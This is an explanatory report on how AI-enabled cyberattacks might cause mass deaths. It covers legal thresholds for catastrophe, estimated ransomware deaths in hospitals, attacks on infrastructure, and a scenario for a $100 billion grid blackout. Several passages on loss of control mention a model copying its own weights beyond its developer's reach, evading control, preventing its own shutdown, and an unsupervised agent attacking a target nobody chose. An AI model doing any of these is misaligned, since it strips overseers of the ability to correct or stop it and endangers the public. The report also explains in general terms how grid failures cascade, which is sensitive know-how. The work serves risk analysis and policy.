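# How AI-enabled cyberattacks could cause mass deaths, and how computer security bears on losing control of AI

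## What is an AI-enabled cyberattack, and when does it count as catastrophic?

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter, disrupt or take over computers without their owner's permission. Criminals do this mostly for money, and states do it to spy, sabotage and prepare for war. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, an AI system does a substantial part of the work, whether or not a person directs it. What counts as substantial is a matter of judgement. An attack clearly qualifies if a gang gives an AI system a list of companies and the system steals their files on its own, but it hardly qualifies if the gang only uses a chatbot to correct the English in its fraudulent emails.

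Most of the systems at issue are AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools. An agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command until it reaches the goal or someone stops it. The model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They are stored in files that people can copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or oversight.

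### How an intrusion proceeds

An intrusion has three broad stages: entry, spread, and effect. To get in, attackers trick an employee into giving up a password, buy a stolen one, or use a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software. A working method for using the flaw is called an exploit. If the software's maker has no fix yet, the flaw is a zero-day, and defenders can do little about it directly. Most known flaws have a fix, but hospitals and utilities can take months to install it, so attackers often don't need a zero-day.

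The first computer that attackers break into is rarely the one they want, so they use it to look for more passwords and for machines that accept each other's connections with few checks, until they have an administrator's rights. They then copy files, erase them, encrypt them and demand a ransom, or send false commands to equipment.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide this sequence more finely. They use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under fourteen tactics, including initial access, execution and impact. The division matters because an attack usually fails if any necessary step fails, so moderate help at every step can improve an attacker's chances more than a lot of help at one. For example, if an attack needs five independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance at each,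 the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 80%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time.

Software affects the physical world through operational technology (OT), the computers that control pumps, breakers and furnaces, as opposed to the office information technology (IT) that handles email and invoices. Industrial controllers, small rugged computers that engineers often call PLCs, do much of the work in OT. A controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target that an engineer has set, and opens a valve or trips a breaker to correct the difference. Operators watch the process on screens that use the same data. An attacker who reaches the controller can change what the machine does, and may also be able to change what the operators see. Many companies now link OT to their office networks for remote maintenance or production figures, and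 an intruder can use those links to move from the office network into OT.

An attacker who gets that far still faces obstacles to killing anyone. Many plants have protective devices that work independently of the controller, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure regardless of the software, and staff can often run equipment by hand. The attacker has to understand the particular plant as well as its computers. But an attack can also do physical harm without touching OT. If a hospital loses its patient records and laboratory systems, treatment slows even if its ventilators still work.

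### Who attacks

Attackers differ enormously in what they can do. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of "operational capacity" that runs from OC1 to OC5, which analysts of AI risk have adopted. The examples for OC3 and OC4 below follow two of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Level | Who | Example |
|---|---|---|
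| OC1 | Amateurs | A teenager runs a downloaded tool against any website where it happens to work |
| OC2 | Professionals who take opportunities as they come | A lone criminal enters small firms that have not installed a known fix, and sells the access |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | A ransomware gang encrypts a large company's files and demands payment |
| OC4 | Capable state agencies in their ordinary operations | A military unit disrupts another country's infrastructure |
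| OC5 | The strongest states in their top-priority operations | An intelligence service prepares for years to sabotage a rival's weapons programme |

The scale can be used to describe uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than without it. If AI lets an OC2 criminal do what used to take an OC3 syndicate, more people can mount that attack, and the newcomers may not share the syndicate's reasons for restraint. But the scale measures attackers' capability, so it doesn't predict the damage in a given case. An amateur who happens to find an unprotected water plant could do more harm than a state agency that only wants to read documents.

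### How many deaths make a catastrophe

There is no agreed numerical threshold for a catastrophic cyberattack, and published thresholds have changed. The August 2025 edition of the risk management framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, focused on events with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, whether from weapons of mass destruction or from "cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure" (xAI, 2025). By the end of December, xAI had replaced that threshold with the definition in a new Californian law (xAI, 2025). The edition that took effect on 30 June 2026 describes the company's main risk domains without giving a number of deaths or a sum of money (xAI, 2026).

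The Californian law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on 29 September 2025 and covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online library of AI policy documents, gives the law's definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition requires, in part, a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on or use of a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident.

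The rest concerns conduct. The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- helping someone, as an expert could, to make or release a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

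New York has adopted nearly the same wording. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property, so stock-market losses alone cannot make a minor incident count as catastrophic. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

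Legislators in both states initially set a higher casualty threshold. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a State Assembly analysis. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied the term "critical harm" to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act* (2025).

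Researchers tend to use "catastrophic" for something far larger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the examples of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has analysed a scenario with $100 billion in damage.

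| Source | People | Money | Money divided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Chin | Several million deaths | No figure | None |
| GovAI scenario | No figure | $100 billion | None |

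The last column divides the financial threshold by the human one, and none of these bodies presents the result as the value of a life. The two thresholds are only loosely related. Between SB 53 and Saeri and colleagues, the financial threshold rises a hundredfold, while the human one rises twenty thousandfold. Every definition with both figures joins them with "or", so an event can qualify without any deaths.

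The definition of "catastrophic" affects how to read forecasts. Saeri and colleagues report that a surveyed panel of 272 AI risk experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a probability above 10% of catastrophic outcomes over 2025–2030 if business continued as usual. A purely financial disaster would meet that definition, so this is not necessarily a forecast of millions of deaths.

### Counting dollars

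Most quantitative work on cyberattacks counts money. Murray and colleagues are explicit about how. Their models combine the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. With single figures the calculation would be:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They put a range of values on each factor and draw many random samples, which gives a spread of outcomes measured in economic damage per year. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

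This choice is sensible because companies and insurers record ransoms, lost sales and repair bills, whereas the death certificate of someone who died because of a cyberattack may list only a stroke or an infection. To count such deaths, researchers have to estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the attack.

Expected annual damage doesn't distinguish frequent, smaller losses from a rare, very large one. Fifty gangs that each try four times a year, succeed one time in twenty and cause $10 million of damage per success produce an expected $100 million of damage a year. So does a single state that makes one attempt a year with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The two may be comparable for an insurer, but they are different problems for someone who wants to know whether thousands could die.

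Financial loss is also a poor guide to how many people an attack hurts. An attack that stops car factories for a month might ruin $2 billion of equipment and injure nobody, while one that disables emergency care in a poor district might cost $30 million and kill 45 people. Only the first would meet the size test in SB 53. Readers also can't work out deaths from a dollar estimate, because a billion dollars in losses could come from spoiled stock or from a week without heating in January. Where later evidence comes only in dollars, it supports conclusions about disruption much better than conclusions about deaths.

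AI companies' safety policies often give no figure for what counts as catastrophic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies and found that their thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several have since published fuller policies, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still faults them for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds.

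### Two routes to harm

People can use AI to attack, and AI systems can also act outside human direction. The usual worry about the second possibility is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that differ from those its developer or user intended. Misalignment need not lead to disaster if people can notice it and step in. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system that is doing harm, and it comes in degrees. xAI's 2026 framework defines it in nearly the same words but does not require that harm has begun.

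SB 53 covers more of the second route than the first. Its definition of catastrophe includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades control. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* shortens the cyber clause to "autonomous" attacks, which seems a fair reading. If a ransomware gang closely directed an AI system throughout an attack and 200 hospital patients died, the cyber clause would therefore not cover the attack, even though the Act's opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers. The omission is considerable, because such an attack needs no new kind of AI behaviour.

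Real cases may not fit neatly into either category. Chin treats cyber offence and loss of control as separate risks but places humans and AI systems at the ends of a spectrum, with varying autonomy in between. Suppose a criminal directs an agent to attack one company and leaves it unsupervised overnight, and the agent also breaks into a supplier that no person chose as a target. The cyber clause could plausibly cover the second break-in, because it depends on whether a human is supervising during the act and makes no exception for attacks that a human began.

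AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control overlap most clearly in the skills they require. xAI notes in its 2026 framework that many loss-of-control scenarios assume a model can copy itself across servers undetected or prevent its own shutdown. Both take the skills of a good hacker. A developer that measures how well its model breaks into computers therefore gathers evidence about both dangers, although skill alone doesn't show whether the model would act against instructions.

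Cyberattacks and loss of control also overlap in the security of model weights. A foreign agency might steal the weights, or a misaligned model might copy its own weights to a machine outside the company. The motives differ, but in both cases many of the same security measures would have had to fail, and a copy could then run where the developer can't monitor it or shut it down.

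## Have cyberattacks killed people so far?

Cyberattacks have almost certainly killed people, but in small numbers, and almost all the evidence comes from hospitals. The best estimate is that ransomware killed around 70 older patients in the United States between 2016 and 2021. Attacks on power, heating and water systems have cut off services for hours or days without any confirmed deaths. There is no public evidence that AI has played a part in any death so far.

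### What ransomware does to hospital patients

When ransomware locks a hospital's computers, staff can lose access to medical records, allergy lists, scans and laboratory results at the same time. They write on paper, cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere. Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, wasn't sure whether patients die as a result. She told Tradeoffs (2023), an American health policy podcast, that a lot of medical care doesn't make patients healthier, so slightly less of it might do no harm.

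To find out, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) combined a list of ransomware attacks with claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, in *Hacked to Pieces?*. The list in an earlier working paper with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) contained 374 attacks on healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021, 74 of which hit a total of 163 hospitals.

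The researchers relied on the fact that hospitals can't predict when an attack will come, so they can't choose their patients with it in mind. But it would be misleading simply to compare patients who were in hospital when the attack began with patients whose stays had just ended, because people who stay longer tend to be sicker. The researchers therefore measured the same gap at hospitals that had escaped attack, and subtracted it:

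effect = (death rate of patients still in the attacked hospital − death rate of patients whose stays there had ended) − (the same gap at comparison hospitals)

According to the appendix to the 2026 article, the death rate at comparison hospitals was 2.8 percentage points higher among patients still there on the date of the attack than among those whose stays had ended. At attacked hospitals the gap was about 4.0 points, so roughly 1.2 points could be attributed to the attack. After Neprash and colleagues adjusted for age, existing illnesses and type of admission, the effect was 1.27 points, a 34% increase relative to the average death rate of 3.7%.

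The comparison hospitals were in the same state as the attacked one but outside its local area, because nearby hospitals take in the patients it turns away. The researchers also compared attacked hospitals with ones that criminals attacked at least five weeks later, and found a relative rise of 38%. This second comparison should address the concern that criminals pick hospitals that are unusual in some way.

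News reports often give an outdated toll of 42 to 67 deaths, as SecureWorld (2024) did. According to Paubox, an email security company, that range came from an earlier version of the analysis. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, gives the estimate as 69 to 76 deaths, or about one a month.

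| Version | Comparison hospitals | Rise in death rate | Relative rise | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 working paper | Same state, escaped attack | 0.77 points | 21% | 42 |
| 2023 working paper | Attacked later | 1.2 points | 36% | 67 |
| 2026 article | Same state, escaped attack, closely matched | 1.27 points | 34% | 69 |
| 2026 article | Attacked later | 1.40 points | 38% | 76 |

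The pairing of deaths with estimates in the last column is an inference, but the arithmetic supports it. Dividing the deaths by the rise in the death rate gives between 5,400 and 5,600 patients in every row. The estimated death toll therefore seems to have risen because the estimated risk to each patient rose, not because the researchers found more patients.

The statistical uncertainty is much wider than either range. The standard error in the appendix implies a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points around the 1.27-point estimate, or very roughly 20 to 115 deaths. The lowest estimate in the table also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, there is good reason to think the effect is real. McGlave and colleagues found a larger rise in deaths, of 36% to 55%, in the 31 attacks where news coverage described diverted ambulances or delayed care, as you would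 expect if disruption was killing people.

In the working paper, however, McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after going home, in which case the attacks shortened their lives by weeks. Or the effect may be too small to detect among the larger number of deaths over a longer period.

On the other hand, the count covers only patients in Medicare's traditional fee-for-service plan who were already in hospital when the attack began. It leaves out many others whom an attack could harm, including younger patients and everyone who arrived during the attack. McGlave and colleagues estimated that patients admitted in the first week of an attack were 13% to 15% more likely to die in hospital, but they warn that this estimate is harder to interpret because hospitals change whom they admit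 during an attack.

The count also excludes people ambulances took elsewhere. Neprash and colleagues found no detectable rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, but an average over all patients could hide harm to the few who need treatment within minutes. Straw and colleagues cite a study of cardiac arrests near one attacked hospital, in which the share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. The size of that fall is very uncertain because few cardiac arrests happen during a single attack.

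Even if the true toll was several times the estimate, it would be in the hundreds over six years. The estimate averages about one death per attack, far below the casualty threshold in the Californian and New York laws.

### Individual deaths

The strongest evidence linking a single named cyberattack to a death comes from London. On 3 June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs laboratories for National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and family doctors in the south-east of the city. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. A patient of the King's College Hospital trust died unexpectedly during the attack. According to The Record's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient’s death, says Britain’s NHS*, the trust's investigators found that the attack had caused a long wait for a blood test, and that this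 wait was among "a number of contributing factors" in the death. Their finding does not establish that the patient would have lived without the attack.

The evidence in other cases is weaker. In September 2020, ransomware disabled the computers at Düsseldorf's university hospital, and a woman who needed emergency care died after an ambulance took her to a hospital farther away. News outlets described her as a victim of the attack, but German prosecutors investigated and did not establish that the delay had caused her death.

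In 2019 an Alabama hospital lost the use of its computers for eight days. According to *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*, a lawsuit alleged that staff therefore missed signs on a fetal heart monitor that a baby was in danger, and that the baby suffered brain damage and died nine months later. Straw and colleagues report that the first lawsuit to link a cyberattack to an infant's death ended in a settlement, which leaves open whether the attack caused the death.

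Attackers can also contribute to a death without disrupting any treatment. In Finland, a hacker stole therapy notes from Vastaamo, a psychotherapy provider, and blackmailed the patients. Straw and colleagues say this contributed to one patient's suicide.

### Why the deaths are hard to count

WannaCry shows how difficult this is even for a large, famous attack. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* reports that this self-spreading ransomware infected more than 80 NHS hospitals in May 2017, and that they diverted ambulances and cancelled operations. Ghafur and colleagues studied the attack's effects on the NHS and found no rise in mortality.

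A later study seems to contradict them, but its finding shouldn't be read as an effect of the attack. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* was mainly about whether hospitals that share data with family doctors do better, but it also reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index 7.3 points higher in 2017. If 100 on the index means the expected number of deaths, as it commonly does, 7.3 points over a year equals nearly four ordinary weeks' deaths. An attack that disrupted hospitals for about a week would have had to raise deaths in that week almost fivefold, and someone would have noticed. A more plausible explanation is that the hospitals with outdated computers had other problems too.

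A smaller effect is easy to miss. If 100 Medicare patients are in a hospital when ransomware strikes, the American study implies about one death beyond the several that would have happened anyway. No doctor could tell which death the attack caused. Researchers can detect the effect only by pooling data from many attacks, and few countries have records that allow this.

Hospitals may also fail to report the harm they do see. Straw and colleagues describe staff who said that fear of losing their jobs had deterred them from reporting problems. Reporting systems are often electronic, so the same attack can disable them. The reviewers therefore searched Reddit, an online forum, as well as 59 published studies. The posts supplied 184 of the 316 harms in their database and included more harms to psychiatric and neurological patients than the studies did. Clinicians checked that each post was relevant,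 but anonymous posts are very hard to verify, so the database is better evidence of how attacks can harm patients than of how often they do.

The American study also ends in 2021, and cyber extortion has grown a great deal since then. The security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești* ("We will see loss of life"), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about a Financial Times analysis. These figures cover all kinds of victims, so they can't be used to estimate hospital deaths, but it would be surprising if the deaths had stopped. Charl van der Walt, the company's head of research, said that some of the 2026 cases did not involve AI, and that none of the cases his team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI.

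### Attacks with physical effects

Attacks on operational technology could kill people more directly. The best-known examples come from Ukraine, where hackers cut off electricity to parts of the country in December 2015 and again in December 2016. Investigators blamed groups linked to Russian military intelligence. Engineers restored the supply within hours both times, partly by operating equipment by hand. In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in the western city of Lviv left hundreds of apartment buildings without heat for about two days in freezing weather.

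No deaths have been confirmed from these attacks, but here too they would be hard to detect. In a city of 700,000 people where 1.3% die each year, about 25 die on an average day, so the city's statistics wouldn't show it if two days without heating killed three frail residents. Longer blackouts can kill people, and the next section covers how many.

The most alarming case is a 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malicious software that researchers named Triton. It targeted the plant's safety system, a separate set of controllers that shuts the process down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. Without that system, a fault that would normally cause a harmless shutdown could cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas. According to Adevărul, the attack could have caused a major accident, but the software unexpectedly made the plant shut down. The attackers' mistake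 is therefore part of the reason nobody died at the plant. It isn't clear whether they meant to cause an accident or only wanted the ability to cause one later.

NotPetya, also in 2017, caused far more damage, estimated at about $10 billion, but no comparable physical danger. The software, which governments have linked to Russia, first hit Ukraine's financial and energy infrastructure and then spread to other countries. The attacker's choice of target did not limit who suffered, which is why the attack matters to the question of mass deaths. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that his reasonable worst case is an accident of this kind with an AI component, in which ambulances have to turn back and shops can't take payments.

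Nobody has shown that AI had a role in any of these attacks. The evidence for 2026 is less clear. In August, The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown, according to the Axios article *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). The Telegraph said the attack did not affect the wider electricity supply, and neither report describes a specific role for AI.

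Around the same time, a series of attacks on American water systems began. Hackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that has played a key part in the attacks. AI therefore probably helped with at least some of them, though they might have succeeded without it. Sabin describes the disruption as limited and mentions no deaths.

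### Does the low toll mean that the danger is low?

Sceptics can point out that armies and intelligence services have had decades to turn hacking into a deadly weapon, with modest results. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) set out this record in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, although they think AI will change it. They argue that cyberattacks have helped in war mainly when the attacker was much stronger, and then only in support of conventional forces. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it tried to cripple the country's communications and energy supply with cyberattacks, but the effects were limited and Ukraine recovered quickly.

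There are good technical reasons for this. An attack usually leaves the equipment intact, so engineers can reinstall the software or close a breaker by hand. An attack also depends on the exact state of the target's computers, so a routine update can ruin months of preparation. Once an attacker has used a method, defenders can study it and fix the flaw it exploited. Bahrami and colleagues also cite Lennart Maschmeyer, a security scholar, who argues that speed, intensity and control work against each other. An attacker in a hurry has less time to learn how a power station works, and one who wants to do the most damage may lose control of where it occurs, as seems to have happened with NotPetya.

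This is strong evidence that hacking is a poor way to win a war, but an attack that fails to change a government's behaviour could still kill thousands of civilians. Restoring the computers also doesn't undo any harm to the people who depended on them. In the American study, the attacked hospitals were back to their normal number of patients within three weeks, but some of the patients who were there when the attack began had died.

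The other reply is that attackers have held back. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who helped stop WannaCry, told the Financial Times that China, Russia and the United States spend much of their effort building tools for future use, so outsiders see only the tools these states have used. A state that could black out a rival's cities has a reason not to do so in peacetime, since the rival might respond with missiles.

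Criminals want to be paid, which gives them a different reason for restraint. Karen Sprenger, who negotiates with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, told Tradeoffs about an attack on a clinic that provided chemotherapy and dialysis. The attacker asked for $1.5 million. Sprenger told him that critically ill patients were going without care and that the clinic couldn't afford the price, and he eventually settled for $435,000. Tradeoffs could not independently confirm the story. Sprenger thinks some gangs have a little compassion, though not enough to hand over the decryption key without payment.

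Restraint probably explains only part of why criminals' cyberattacks have killed so few people. McGlave and colleagues point to evidence that large ransomware groups deliberately targeted healthcare during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a gang that attacks hospitals has already accepted that patients may die, although it gains nothing from killing as many as possible. For states, the invasion of Ukraine is evidence against the restraint explanation. Russia was already bombing the same infrastructure that its hackers were trying to disable, so it had little reason to hold back, yet its cyberattacks still achieved little. The case for restraint is stronger for states at peace, which may never have used their best tools, but it is hard to test because we can't observe whether unused tools would have worked.

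Technical difficulty and restraint probably each explain part of why the toll has been low, so the future risk depends both on whether AI makes attacks easier and on who gains the ability to carry them out. Bahrami and colleagues emphasise difficulty, which they attribute largely to the limited number of skilled people and the speed at which they work. They argue that AI could let attackers do damage faster than defenders can repair it. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, emphasises access. He says criminal groups can now obtain capabilities that used to belong to intelligence services and armies, and he expects attacks on operational technology to cause deaths.

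The historical record is too short to show on its own how likely a cyberattack that kills thousands is. If the risk were a constant 20% a year, there would be only about a 9% chance of getting through the eleven years since the first Ukrainian blackout without such an attack, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. But the chance of eleven years without one would be 57% if the yearly risk were 5%, and 90% if it were 1%. The record therefore does little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk, and over a few decades the difference between them is very large. The calculation also assumes that attackers' abilities and motives stay the same, an assumption that Lee and Bahrami and colleagues reject.

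## Could a cyberattack cause a blackout that kills thousands?

A cyberattack could kill thousands by cutting off their electricity, but the blackout would have to be far larger and longer than any that hackers have caused. Death tolls from past blackouts suggest that a week without power for 100 million people would kill very roughly 3,000 to 8,000 of them. Accidents have caused very wide blackouts, but engineers have usually restored power within a day or two. An attacker who wanted to kill thousands would therefore have to cut the power and keep engineers from restoring it.

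### How a grid fails

Power grids store little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use from moment to moment. Most large generators on a grid spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if customers draw less, it rises. Operators correct the difference with reserve power stations and batteries.

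Grid equipment can suffer damage if the frequency, voltage or current strays too far from normal. Devices called protective relays detect this and open a circuit breaker, which disconnects, or "trips", the equipment. This protects the equipment, but when a big power station trips, the others have to cover the shortfall. If they can't, the frequency drops further and more stations trip.

Power lines can bring each other down too. Suppose three parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts, and each is carrying 70. If one trips, its load shifts immediately to the other two, which must then carry 105 each. They trip as well, and the area they supplied loses power. This is called a cascading failure. If each line had been carrying 60 megawatts, the remaining two would have carried 90 each and the power would have stayed on. The same fault can therefore be harmless on a mild night and disastrous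 on a hot afternoon, when air conditioning pushes up demand.

Grid operators sometimes deliberately cut power to some customers to prevent a cascading failure. During a severe winter storm in February 2021, Texas came close to losing its whole grid, and operators imposed rolling blackouts to save it. Roughly 12 million Texans lost power over five days, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*.

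After a cascade, most of the equipment is usually intact because the relays have protected it. Restarting is still slow, since most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with the few that can start without outside power, then reconnect the grid piece by piece while keeping supply and demand in balance. Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *Blackout in Spain*, an analysis of the emergency services' response, reports that Spain had restored 55% of its supply by 22:55. The grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day, and a government report later blamed a technical fault.

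Damage to large transformers is much harder to reverse. They change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances and then enter local networks. Manufacturers often build them to order, they are hard to transport, and a replacement may take years, as Security Magazine notes. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026), the United States can't make its own extra-high-voltage transformers. If an attack destroyed enough large transformers, operators would still have working power stations but couldn't deliver all the electricity, and might have to ration it for months.

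Software can do physical damage of this kind, at least in a laboratory. In 2007, American government engineers wrecked a generator by sending commands to its circuit breaker. But they had switched off its protective equipment first, and specialists disagree about whether a real attacker could do the same. In *Hacking the Grid*, Zonouz (2026) describes research in which malware took over a controller and sent operators false readings that looked normal. He warns that such an attack could cause fires or explosions, and that the damage could take months to repair.

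Relays make lasting damage difficult because they disconnect equipment that is at risk, which tends to cause a blackout that operators can reverse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, suggests that hackers could make digital thermostats switch on and off repeatedly, causing surges that would burn out transformers. But relays are designed to disconnect transformers in such conditions, so a blackout seems more likely. To destroy the transformers, an attacker would probably have to disable the relays too. The hackers who cut off power in Kyiv in 2016 apparently tried to disable some relays, which would have made it dangerous to restore power, but that part of the attack failed because of errors in their software.

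### What would a $100 billion attack take?

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by GovAI, is the most useful analysis of a very large attack. It estimates that to cause $100 billion in economic damage, an AI-enabled attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week. GovAI describes this as four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

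A rough calculation supports that comparison. If 100 million people lost power for a week, they would lose about 17 billion person-hours of electricity. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.4 million customer-hours, which is smaller by a factor of about 12,000. A customer is usually a household or a business, and if each one stood for 2.5 people, the factor would be about 5,000, so hackers would still have to cause a far larger blackout than they have so far.

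GovAI examines two pathways to a blackout of this size. In one, attackers physically damage critical equipment, and operators can't restore full service until they repair or replace it. In the other, attackers trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. Operators would otherwise start restoring power within hours, so the attackers would need to keep disrupting the grid after everyone knew about them, while engineers disconnected computers, reinstalled software and sent crews to work the breakers by hand. Operators who don't trust their instruments might also prolong the blackout by leaving equipment off longer than necessary.

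In both pathways, the main obstacle seems to be organisation. GovAI did not find a single technical bottleneck in either, but attackers would have to combine many kinds of expertise against dozens or even hundreds of targets. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the American grid as three separate interconnections, each with thousands of utilities that differ in their budgets, technical support and security standards. A break-in that works at one utility may therefore fail at the next, and the attackers need specialists who understand the equipment at each.

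The need for secrecy makes coordination even harder. Suppose attackers have to stay hidden in 50 networks until a chosen day, and the discovery of any one intrusion alerts all the other victims. If they have an independent 90% chance of staying hidden in each network, their chance of staying hidden in all 50 is only 0.5%. If the chance for each network is 99%, that rises to about 60%. Secrecy is therefore a major obstacle for a human team that makes occasional mistakes, but the obstacle could shrink quickly if AI agents became able to do the same careful work at every site.

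Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, argues that solar panels and batteries can make the grid more resilient, because an attacker has to disrupt many more devices to cause a blackout. This depends on the devices being different enough that each needs its own attack, and they may not be. Idaho National Laboratory estimates that Chinese manufacturers make 70–90% of essential grid components, including inverters, batteries and control systems. If thousands of devices share the same flawed software, an attacker might compromise them all with one method.

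A recent model of the Texas grid shows that attacking many targets doesn't always require many separate break-ins. *Compromising 5.4% of Texas' Battery Fleet Could Black Out the Grid* (Alger, 2026) reports that the company Centrii estimated an attack on about 1,500 battery units could affect 30 million people and cause up to $65 billion in damage. Because this is a vendor's model, it deserves less weight than a test or an independent study.

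### The Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout*, published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, described a blackout on this scale before GovAI did, to help insurers estimate their losses. In the scenario, hackers take 50 of the almost 700 generators in the north-eastern United States offline and cause a blackout of about four days, according to Fortune (2015). It leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, without power and costs the economy $243 billion, as Insurance Journal reports. In the most extreme version, hackers take twice as many generators offline and the cost exceeds $1 trillion. Lloyd's expected deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed.

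*Business Blackout* is better as a study of consequences than as evidence that the attack is feasible. Specialists checked that the effects were plausible, but for security reasons the report gives only superficial details of the method. The 50 generators provide about a tenth of the region's generating capacity. Grids keep reserves to cover such losses, so the attack would be much more likely to set off a cascade when demand was high and reserves were low.

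GovAI's scenario implies about $140 of damage per person per day without power, while the Lloyd's scenario implies about $650, perhaps partly because Lloyd's counts disruption that spreads through supply chains. At the Lloyd's rate, a week-long blackout affecting only 22 million people would cause $100 billion in damage. So damage of $100 billion doesn't necessarily mean that 100 million people lost power.

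A winter storm in Texas in 2021 led to a blackout that affected roughly 12 million people. The official death toll was 246, and damage from the storm was expected to exceed $100 billion. Much of that damage came from the cold itself, so the blackout alone cost less.

### Is this scenario a good trigger for safeguards?

Some AI companies promise to adopt stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of capability. GovAI concludes that the ability to enable a $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly measures aimed specifically at that scenario.

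The argument depends on who uses the AI system. A system that let people with little skill black out 100 million homes and workplaces could probably help them do even worse things in other fields, so a developer that waited for this ability to appear would have waited too long. The strongest states may already be able to carry out such an attack. Outside active conflict, they seem to hold back mainly because the victim might retaliate or the conflict might escalate, so it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

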